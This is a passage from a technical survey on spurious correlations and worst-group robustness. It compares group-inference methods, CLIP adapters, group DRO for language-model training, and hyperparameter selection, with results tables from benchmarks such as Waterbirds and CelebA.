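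Group DRO with environments inferred by EIIL reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. On CivilComments it reached 67.0%, compared with 61.6% for ERM and 69.8% for group DRO with true group labels. Tuning on CivilComments used worst-group validation accuracy, so the full procedure still used group labels.

Creager and colleagues also tested how EIIL performs when its reference model does not rely on the spurious feature. They used a two-class version of ColorMNIST in which digit shape is the core feature and color matches the label in 85% of training images. They flipped some labels at random to control how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% of labels flipped, ERM relied on color, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with known environments. With fewer than 10% flipped, ERM learned shape and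 did well, but EIIL failed because it treated shape as the feature to avoid.

### Held-out mistakes

Methods based on training errors depend on a well-chosen stopping point. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by judging each example with a network that did not train on it. Cross-risk minimization (XRM) has five steps:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one of two twin networks on each.
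2. At every update, let each twin predict the examples in the other twin's half.
3. Replace an example's label with this held-out prediction, with a probability that grows with the prediction's confidence.
4. Among the hyperparameter settings tried, keep the twins with the most changed labels at the end of training.
5. Put an example in the second environment if either twin misclassifies it according to its original label.

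If the held-out prediction has probability $p$ and there are $K$ classes, the replacement probability in step 3 is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{K}{K-1}$$

With two classes, the probability of changing a label is $2p - 1$. Suppose one twin was not trained on a particular image of a waterbird on land, and assigns probability 0.95 to "landbird". XRM then changes the image's label to "landbird" with probability 0.9, and the other twin trains on the changed label. This way, each twin strengthens the other's reliance on the background. On Waterbirds, nearly all the examples whose labels changed were in the two minority groups.

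The method assumes that confident mistakes on held-out examples come from the shortcut. It needs no group labels, because the last step also assigns validation examples to environments. It takes about as long as one ERM run. Pezeshki and colleagues gave the resulting groups to several methods and compared them with human group labels.

| Benchmark | Group DRO, human labels | Group DRO, XRM | Subsampling, human labels | Subsampling, XRM |
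|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% | 72.1% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 73.8% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| ColorMNIST, two classes | 10.1% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 65.2% |

With group DRO, XRM's groups work about as well as human labels on the first four benchmarks, although the group DRO baseline is weak on Waterbirds. With subsampling, XRM's groups compare less well with human labels, especially on CivilComments. Over all seven datasets in the comparison, group DRO averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human labels, but without ColorMNIST the averages are 79.5% and 80.1%. ColorMNIST's human labels record which of two environments an image came from, and color predicts the class label well in both, so balancing the environments cannot remove the shortcut.

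Garg and colleagues' own method, from June 2026, builds the partition into the classifier. Their neural classification tree starts with one output, or leaf, per class. After a round of training, it splits each class into an "easy" leaf for examples it classified correctly and a "hard" leaf for its mistakes. The next round trains the network to predict these leaves, and training can continue for up to three rounds. At test time, the highest-scoring leaf determines the class and shows whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples.

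After the first split, the hard leaves captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men, but also many majority examples. The published rates and training counts imply that minority images make up only about a third of the hard examples in Waterbirds, and that blond men make up about 15% of the hard blond leaf in CelebA.

Garg and colleagues prove that errors are a good sign of minority membership if the first model nearly always follows the spurious attribute. If it departs from the attribute in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, the minority share of its errors is

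$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the formula gives 72%, about twice the share implied by the measured rates, so the real network probably follows the background less closely than the formula assumes. Worst-group accuracy was still 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, well above GEORGE's, and the method used no group labels for tuning. On the five-class ColorMNIST, it was 72.9%, slightly below GEORGE's.

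### Comparing two datasets

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) uses a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. For example, 85% of birds on water are waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, but only 22% are in the official validation set. A feature of the bird itself would predict the label equally well in both sets.

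Their method, GIC, trains a classifier whose output $\hat{y}_s$ should be the spurious attribute. It minimizes

$$H\left(y^{\text{tr}}, \hat{y}_s^{\text{tr}}\right) - \gamma\, \text{KL}\left(P(y^{\text{tr}} \mid \hat{y}_s^{\text{tr}})\,\|\,P(y^{\text{c}} \mid \hat{y}_s^{\text{c}})\right)$$

where "tr" marks the training data and "c" the comparison data. The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the output predicts the class labels well in training. The KL divergence is high when the link between output and label changes in the comparison data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. With $\gamma = 0$, GIC is ordinary ERM, and its output is a prediction of the class. If the comparison data have no class labels, Han and Zou replace the labels in the second term with embeddings.

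GIC found more than 60% of minority examples on every benchmark, and more than 80% on ColorMNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. Han and Zou tested the groups inferred by GIC and two alternatives with four second-step training methods. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two images, such as photos of two blond people of different genders. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA).

| Second step | Waterbirds, ERM groups | Waterbirds, EIIL groups | Waterbirds, GIC groups | CelebA, ERM groups | CelebA, EIIL groups | CelebA, GIC groups |
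|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2% | 80.2% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Upsampling | 83.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |

GIC's groups perform best in every comparison, but its lead over EIIL never exceeds 4.5 points, or about eight of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set. The choice of second step matters more, changing GIC's result on CelebA by up to 7.3 points.

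Some of GIC's errors follow visible traits. Of the CelebA photographs whose gender it got wrong, 91.7% were of women with short hair and the rest were of men with long hair. Such errors put blond women into the group that GIC infers to be blond men, which weakens subsampling. Han and Zou suggest that these errors help mixup, because a blend with a short-haired person breaks the link between blond hair and a feminine appearance. Their evidence is thin, since mixup scored 89.3% on CelebA with true group labels and 89.4% with GIC's.

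GIC uses a comparison set with different group proportions, which is additional information, although Han and Zou describe the method as needing none. They also chose the number of training epochs by WGA on group-labelled validation data. If no second dataset is available, they propose resampling the training data according to an ERM model's errors, which brings back the assumption that those errors mark the minority groups.

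### Why the data alone cannot reveal the core feature

All of these methods need an assumption or extra data because the training distribution does not determine which feature is core. Suppose shape and color each match the label in 80% of images, independently of each other. Swapping the two features leaves the distribution unchanged. An algorithm that receives only images and labels must therefore behave the same way whether shape or color is core, and it will be wrong in one of those cases.

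*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the features don't have to be equally predictive. It describes two ways of generating the same data, each with two equally large environments. The table gives the share of examples in which each feature matches the label.

| Core feature | Feature measured | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
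| Shape | Color | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Color | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Color | Color | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Whichever feature is core, both features match the label in 63.75% of the pooled examples, only shape in 11.25%, only color in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The core feature can be identified by comparing environments, because only its link to the label is constant across them. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any such distribution, another generating process produces the same data but has different core features.

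They then built both cases from colored digits. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, color is core |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL treats color as the shortcut in both cases, which is correct when shape is the core feature but badly hurts performance when color is. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same pattern for XRM with group DRO, which scored 71% to ERM's 37% when shape was core, but 57% to ERM's 85% when color was core. Such methods implicitly assume that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. This is true by design in most benchmarks, but practitioners have to justify it for their own data.

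### What extra information removes the obstacle

Known environments are enough in Lin and colleagues' example, but they are often unavailable. ZIN, their method, replaces them with an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the data into environments, choosing the division in which the current features look least stable. At the same time, it trains the classifier to use features that remain stable. Two conditions have to hold:

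$$H(Y \mid X_{\text{core}}, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_{\text{core}}) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_k) - H(Y \mid X_k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each spurious feature } X_k$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once the listed variables are known. The first condition requires that $Z$ add no information about the label beyond what the core features provide. The second requires that $Z$ can divide the data so that each spurious feature's link to the label differs between the parts. Lin and colleagues prove, for a model that selects among given features and under some further assumptions, that the conditions are sufficient for ZIN to succeed and that it fails if either is violated.

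The label cannot serve as $Z$. If the environments can depend on the label, one can contain mostly waterbirds and the other mostly landbirds, and then even a core feature appears unstable if it predicts the label imperfectly. EIIL assigns each training example to an environment separately, so it allows such divisions and violates the first condition.

In one test, models had to recognize smiling in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. ZIN received other annotations, such as youth and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM scored 47.6%, EIIL 50.5% and IRM with gender labels 75.0%. For classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate as $Z$ (66.1% against 62.5% accuracy on a new continent). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the first condition, because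 climate helps to predict land cover directly.

Another source of information is an edit that people know should leave the label unchanged, such as replacing the background of a bird photograph. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to help find useful edits:

1. Collect images that the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right, and compare them with images it classifies most confidently.
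2. Have the vision-language model caption both sets, and test which concepts differ between them.
3. Have a language model turn the differences into suspected shortcuts, leaving out properties of the object itself.
4. Edit images to add or remove each suspected shortcut, and have a vision-language model check that the label still fits.
5. Keep the edits that change the classifier's scores more than irrelevant edits do, and retrain on the edited images.

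This procedure produces a description of the shortcut that a person can check, instead of pseudo-labels. In step 3, it relies on the language model's general knowledge to separate the object from its context, so it can fail if that knowledge is wrong for the task.

Alavi tested the procedure in November 2026. When it could choose from the exact edits used to build the benchmarks, it beat methods with group labels on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two shortcuts. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. In a simulation with a linear model and 1,000 otherwise noiseless training points, a single mistake in step 4, an edit that changed the core feature but kept the old label, reduced WGA to zero. Regularization restored some tolerance for such errors.

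### When the network learns the shortcut late

Even if the easier feature is the shortcut, the network may not learn it early enough for inference to work. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* with SpuCoSun, a dataset of four types of scene. The spurious attribute is the category of an object that an image generator added to the scene. For example, recreational scenes usually contain sports equipment, and residential scenes usually contain fruit or vegetables. Each scene type's usual category appears in 98.5% of its images, and each of the other three categories appears in 0.5%. The four scene types and four object categories form 16 groups.

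The dataset has two versions that differ only in these objects. In the fast version, each category has a single kind of object, such as golf balls for sports equipment. In the slow version, each has three, such as golf balls, tennis balls and basketballs. The network takes longer to learn these as one category, but it still learns them before it learns the scenes. Joshi and colleagues tuned every method with group-labelled validation data.

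| Method | Group labels used for training | WGA, fast version | WGA, slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | None | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Spare (another group inference method) | None | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | None | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| DFR | Validation set | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Group balancing | Training set | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Training set | 64.7% | 65.5% |

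The slower shortcut does less harm under ERM, but JTT loses 7.7 points and Spare loses 4.1. Joshi and colleagues found that group inference put more minority examples into majority groups in the slow version. They explain that the network already relies partly on the scene by the time these methods examine it, so it classifies more minority examples correctly.

They conclude that group inference methods generally struggle with slow shortcuts, but EIIL did not. Its WGA was slightly higher in the slow version, where it was about the same as that of group DRO using true labels. Group balancing scored 4.0 points higher than EIIL there, so more accurate groups might still have helped.

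## Applying the methods to vision-language and language models

The networks in most of the experiments so far are small enough to retrain in full. Retraining a large pretrained model takes a lot of compute, so projects often freeze it and train a small component on its embeddings. Models that process text can also use the names of classes and attributes. However, nobody has group labels for the billions of images or documents used in pretraining, and pretraining can introduce its own shortcuts, such as reliance on a watermark.

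### Classifying images without task-specific training

CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. For zero-shot classification, which needs no training on the task, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". If $x$ is the image embedding and $z_y$ the text embedding for class $y$, the prediction is

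$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; \cos(x, z_y)$$

In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested 11 pretrained models on nine benchmarks. They found that CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 36.6% on Waterbirds and 74.0% on CelebA. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports 54.2% and 55.0% for the same model. Different prompts may explain the discrepancy, so papers should report the exact prompts used for zero-shot baselines.

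Training a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings with ERM lowered WGA to 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA. Freezing the pretrained model therefore does not prevent the classifier from relying on a shortcut in the new training data.

The choice of pretrained model also affects WGA. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 open models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between model size and WGA was 0.48 on CelebA but only 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. With another set of prompts, the UrbanCars correlation was 0.19. The amount of training data was a better predictor of WGA on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.41.

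Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars to careful data selection. That figure compares models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B (78.7% on average) with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%). But the two sets of models also differ in architecture, and models trained on DFN-2B, another curated dataset, averaged 62.8%, hardly more than the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

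One SigLIP model reached a WGA of 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars without training on either. Its CelebA score is about the same as Sagawa and colleagues' result for group DRO, so comparing several pretrained models before adapting one is worthwhile. A low zero-shot WGA can result from the prompts rather than a shortcut, because prompts that favor one class lower accuracy on every group in the other class.

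### Contrastive adapters

An adapter is a small network that transforms the frozen embeddings. Zhang and Ré used a two-layer adapter and compared its output with the text embeddings, as in zero-shot classification. When they trained it by ERM on CLIP ResNet-50 embeddings, WGA was 60.8% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA.

Their contrastive adapter adds a loss similar to that of Correct-n-Contrast, but uses zero-shot predictions instead of training a first model. Each comparison involves three kinds of example:

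- An anchor that the zero-shot classifier gets wrong.
- Positives from the same class that it gets right.
- Negatives from other classes whose embeddings are closest to the anchor's.

Zhang and Ré also train with an ordinary classification loss, for which they repeat the misclassified examples until there are as many of them as correctly classified ones.

WGA rose to 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA. The adapter has 263,424 parameters, about 1% as many as a ResNet-50. Trained on only 100 Waterbirds images, including one from the smallest group, the adapter beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points.

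The method uses group labels for tuning but not for training. It is also less suitable for balanced data. On Living-17, where each class is a broad type of animal and the groups are its subtypes, the ordinary adapter scored 70.7% and the contrastive one 62.0%.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, trains only linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings. It has three steps.

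**Project.** PPA removes the directions of the class names from the image embeddings. If the rows of $Z$ are the text embeddings of the class names, the projection is

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

A linear classifier trained on $\Pi x$ has less information about the core feature, so it should rely more on the spurious attribute. Zhu and colleagues support this with a linear regression in which the weight of the spurious feature changes from $\gamma$ to

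$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the spurious feature and $r_o$ the removed core information, each after subtracting the part predictable from the remaining features. The weight rises if the two are positively correlated. This analysis assumes that the projection leaves the spurious feature intact, which may not hold for Waterbirds because the text embedding of "waterbird" could also encode water.

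**Probe.** As in Just Train Twice, the first classifier's mistakes serve as a sign of minority membership. Combining the class with whether the classifier was right gives four pseudo-groups for a two-class task. PPA then trains a second linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict the pseudo-group $\hat{g}$, with the loss

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp\left(h_{\hat{g}}(x) + \tau \log \beta_{\hat{g}}\right)}{\sum_{g} \exp\left(h_g(x) + \tau \log \beta_g\right)}$$

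where $h_g$ is the score for pseudo-group $g$, $\beta_g$ is its share of the training data and $\tau$ is a hyperparameter close to 1. The offset gives common groups a head start during training, so the classifier has to learn higher scores for rare ones. If the pseudo-groups matched the true groups in Waterbirds and $\tau$ were 1, landbirds on land would start $\log(3498/56) \approx 4.1$ ahead of waterbirds on land. PPA drops the offset at test time, which amounts to treating all groups as equally common.

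**Aggregate.** Each class's final weight vector is the sum of its pseudo-groups' weight vectors. If each group's score is the sum of a bird part and a background part, the total for each class contains the same two background parts, which cancel when the classifier compares the classes.

Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as optimal for the average error over groups. But the optimal rule adds the groups' likelihoods, whereas this step adds the logarithms of those likelihoods. The two rules give the same predictions if the core feature depends only on the class, the spurious feature depends only on the attribute, and the two features vary independently within each group. Otherwise, their predictions can differ.

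The table gives WGA on all five benchmarks. BAR contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and diving, each usually done in one kind of location. ViT-L/14 is a larger CLIP image encoder.

| Benchmark | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, contrastive adapter | ResNet-50, PPA | ViT-L/14, ERM | ViT-L/14, contrastive adapter | ViT-L/14, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.9% | 83.7% | 84.3% | 65.9% | 86.9% | 87.2% |
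| CelebA | 11.9% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 28.3% | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| MetaShift | 75.4% | 77.9% | 90.8% | 84.6% | 91.3% | 94.8% |
| Living-17 | 53.3% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| BAR | 54.9% | Not tested | 76.8% | 89.0% | Not tested | 91.5% |

With ResNet-50, PPA's lead over contrastive adapters is only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points (about two photographs) on CelebA. The lead on MetaShift is much larger, but zero-shot classification already scored 86.2% there. Neither method reaches the 92.9% that DFR achieved on Waterbirds with an ordinary ResNet-50, although DFR trains on group-labelled validation data.

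PPA's main advantage is its size. Its second classifier has 4,096 parameters for a two-class task, or 0.016% of the 25.6 million that Zhu and colleagues count in the ResNet-50 model. (Their abstract says less than 0.01%.)

The offset accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds, where WGA was 81.6% without the projection. On CelebA, the projection raised WGA from 70.0% to 91.1%. Using true group labels would have added only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. PPA still needs group labels for tuning, since Zhu and colleagues chose models by worst-group validation accuracy on every benchmark except BAR, which has no validation set.

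### Groups without a shortcut in language models

Researchers who apply group DRO to language models usually define groups by topic, data source, country or task, and aim for similar performance across them. A model that scores well on its worst task may still rely on spurious attributes, because it can use a different shortcut within each task.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) finds conditional value at risk too conservative for single sentences, because the highest-loss sentences it selects include invalid text to which a language model should assign low probability. The paper therefore takes the worst case over mixtures of topics.

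*DoReMi* (2023) uses data sources as groups. Some sources are inherently harder to predict than others, so it compares the model's loss $\ell_\theta$ with the loss $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference model:

$$\min_\theta \max_w \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\left[\ell_\theta(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

For example, a source with a loss of 3.0 and a reference loss of 2.9 gets less weight than one with losses of 1.5 and 1.0. Training a small model produces the weights $w_k$, and their average over training sets the sampling proportions for a much larger model. The main result is faster training, which does not measure worst-group accuracy. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that such weights can oscillate considerably when training uses each document only once.

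*GRAPE* (Fan, Glarou and Jaggi, 2025) gives more weight to the target tasks whose loss is falling most slowly, then samples more from the data sources that help those tasks. A 0.7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on all six target tasks than one trained with uniform sampling, but on one task by only 0.01 points. Accuracy on the worst task rose from 28.1% to 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

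### Groups of people in preference training

Preference training teaches a language model to favor the response $y_w$ that people preferred over the response $y_l$ that they rejected. If one group supplies most of the comparisons, the model may mainly learn that group's preferences. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of the worst group instead:

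$$\min_\pi \max_g \; -\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes departures from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The prompt $x$ includes the group's identity, so the model can give different answers to different groups.

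Ramesh and colleagues tested a squared-loss variant on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was each country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. The test therefore measures agreement with each country's most popular view. The robust version improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing country, but the researchers expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

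*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model, which scores responses, for the worst-case distribution within a fixed distance of the preference data. This method needs no group labels, but the distributions it considers can again include implausible ones.

### Tasks and difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

A common algorithm for training models to reason is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its "group" is a set of answers to one prompt, so it is unrelated to group robustness, although the preference method above has the same initials. The model answers each prompt several times, and answer $j$ earns a reward $r_j$. Its advantage is

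$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, show that when the groups in group DRO are tasks, the GRPO loss is a poor guide to which task needs more weight, because it can be zero both for a task the model always solves and for one it always fails. They use the average reward instead. Using reward alone made the weights collapse onto a single task, so the method also considers each task's recent improvement.

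Prompts with zero advantage also distort the mix of tasks. If two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's give no signal, the first supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts. Ramesh and colleagues correct this by sampling more prompts from tasks like the first.

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into bins by how often at least one of eight answers has recently been correct, and give more weight to bins with a higher average loss. In their main illustration, most of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, which the paper defines as prompts with success rates of 60% to 90%. The method may therefore favor partly solved prompts over the hardest ones, as one would expect from the problem with the GRPO loss.

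The paper's main results are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks, but in a small test on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 39.6% with the paper's method, 37.7% with a simpler version of group DRO and 33.9% with GRPO.

The table compares the gains. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that filters out prompts with no advantage. Pass@8 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight.

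| Source | Groups | Model size | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DoReMi* | Data sources | Weights transferred to a model 30 times larger | Original data mix | 2.6 times faster training |
| Fan and colleagues | Six reasoning tasks | 125 million; 0.7 billion | Uniform sampling | 3.3; 1.5 points in average accuracy |
| Ramesh and colleagues (2024) | Five countries | Gemma, 2 billion | The same squared loss without group weights | Better worst-group accuracy, shown only in plots |
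| Ramesh and colleagues (2026) | Nine tasks; a mix of mathematics, science and puzzles | Qwen2.5, 3 billion; 7 billion | DAPO | 6; 12.6 points in worst-task accuracy |
| Panaganti and colleagues | Difficulty levels | Qwen3, 1.7; 4; 8 billion | GRPO | 4.9; 7.4; 5.6 points in pass@8 |

### Which current models the tests cover

The evidence on shortcuts comes mostly from older models. Zhu and colleagues tested PPA only on versions of CLIP, and Zhang and Ré tested contrastive adapters on images with few models other than CLIP. Sarridis and colleagues cover newer families such as SigLIP 2 and MobileCLIP2, but only without adapting them. For text, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* still used BERT in November 2025.

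Newer language models appear mainly in tests of whether performance is even across groups, with exceptions such as the 2026 work on tool choice by AI agents. The largest model in the preference and reinforcement-learning experiments on even performance has 8 billion parameters. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image captions and a language model to find unexpected associations in vision-language models, which could help extend shortcut tests to models without group labels.

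None of the training experiments above includes proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Outside researchers cannot apply most of the methods to these models, because the methods need access to a model's embeddings or control over its training.

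## Choosing hyperparameters, and the need for group-labelled validation data

Many methods that train without group labels, including contrastive adapters and Project-Probe-Aggregate, still need them in the validation data to tune hyperparameters for worst-group accuracy (WGA). Without these labels, a poor choice of hyperparameters can lower WGA by more than the training method raises it.

### How group labels enter through tuning

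Just Train Twice (JTT) needs a stopping epoch for its first model, an upweighting factor for the examples that model misclassifies, and a learning rate and weight decay. Each affects performance on the rare groups, so the validation criterion determines whether the final model resembles an ERM model or a robust one.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings per method and trained for 360 passes on Waterbirds, so there were 18,000 combinations of settings and stopping point to choose from for each method. Earlier work with group labels probably also shaped their search, and a project with new data would have no such work to draw on. For JTT's first model, they tried 40, 50 or 60 passes on Waterbirds and 1, 5 or 10 on CelebA. These ranges include 60 and 1, the values Liu and colleagues had chosen by validation WGA.

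Liu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning hyperparameters on average validation accuracy instead. The table gives test WGA for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels, Learning from Failure and conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on WGA | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
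| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The ERM model tuned on worst-group accuracy scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods scored lower than this model when tuned on average accuracy, which typically favored weaker weight decay and longer training.

### What average accuracy rewards

Idrissi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on seven methods. The table gives test WGA averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

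| Method | Selected on WGA | Drop | Selected on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 15.6 points | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 19.7 points | 54.4% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 24.4 points | 45.2% |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 13.1 points | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 10.4 points | 68.4% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 17.2 points | 61.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 points | 65.6% |

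ERM selected on WGA beats group DRO selected on average accuracy by 7.9 points, even though group DRO had a group label for every training example. Group labels in training still help, since group DRO leads ERM by 7.0 points when both are selected on WGA and by 7.7 when both are selected on average accuracy. But group labels in validation help about twice as much, improving each method by about 15 points.

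The cause is the small weight of rare groups in the average. Suppose a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the validation data, and a change of settings raises accuracy on it by $\Delta$ but lowers accuracy on everything else by $\delta$. Average accuracy favors the change only if

$$\delta < \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\Delta$$

Blond men make up 0.92% of CelebA's validation set. If new settings raised their accuracy by 40 points but lowered everyone else's by more than 0.37 points, average accuracy would fall, and a researcher selecting on it would reject those settings. Everyone else's accuracy often falls by at least that much when a model stops using a shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer for most of the data. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, fully trained ERM had an average accuracy 3 points above that of early-stopped group DRO, so a researcher selecting on average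 accuracy would have chosen ERM despite its much lower WGA.

Average accuracy is a better selection criterion when the validation set contains many minority examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) tested its method, POTER, on Waterbirds without group labels for training or selection. Selecting on mean validation accuracy gave a WGA of 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the standard version. The official validation set has balanced backgrounds, so the result may not carry over to one as skewed as the training data.

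JTT's 24-point loss on Waterbirds seems to conflict with this result, but the two papers may have calculated the average differently. Liu and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 97.3% for ERM, whereas a plain average over the test images would be about 86%, so they evidently weighted the groups by their training shares. If they did the same in validation, the minority groups counted for only 5% of the selection criterion.

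The harm from a poor criterion also depends on how much WGA varies between settings. Idrissi and colleagues found that, among the five best settings for each method and dataset, WGA varied by at most 2.7 points for methods that train with group labels. For the other methods, it varied by up to 15.7 points, the largest range being that of class-balanced sampling on CivilComments. The methods were most sensitive to the learning rate. The stopping point mattered too, because the WGA of group DRO and both kinds of balanced sampling peaked early and then fell.

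### Worst-class accuracy

Every classification project has class labels, so the lowest accuracy over classes is an easy substitute for WGA. *Change is Hard* compared several such criteria by recording validation results throughout training and checking where each criterion would have stopped. The table shows the average test WGA each one lost compared with stopping at the best WGA. The six datasets include CelebA and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

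| Criterion | Average loss | Loss on CelebA | Loss on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 points | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 points | 30.9 points |

This test covers only the stopping point. In a broader comparison that also included the choice of hyperparameters, replacing WGA with worst-class accuracy lowered performance by less than two points on average. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also uses worst-class accuracy when there are no group labels.

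The criterion works well if the worst group is in the class with the lowest accuracy, as it is in CelebA. Weighting the group accuracies of Liu and colleagues' ERM model by the groups' proportions in the validation set gives an accuracy of about 87% for blond people and 97% for everyone else. A model that predicts "blond" more often should therefore have higher worst-class accuracy and recognize more blond men. But blond men are only 6% of the blond class, so raising their accuracy by 10 points raises the class's accuracy by just 0.6 points. The criterion mainly corrects the imbalance between the classes and may do little to reduce the model's reliance on gender.

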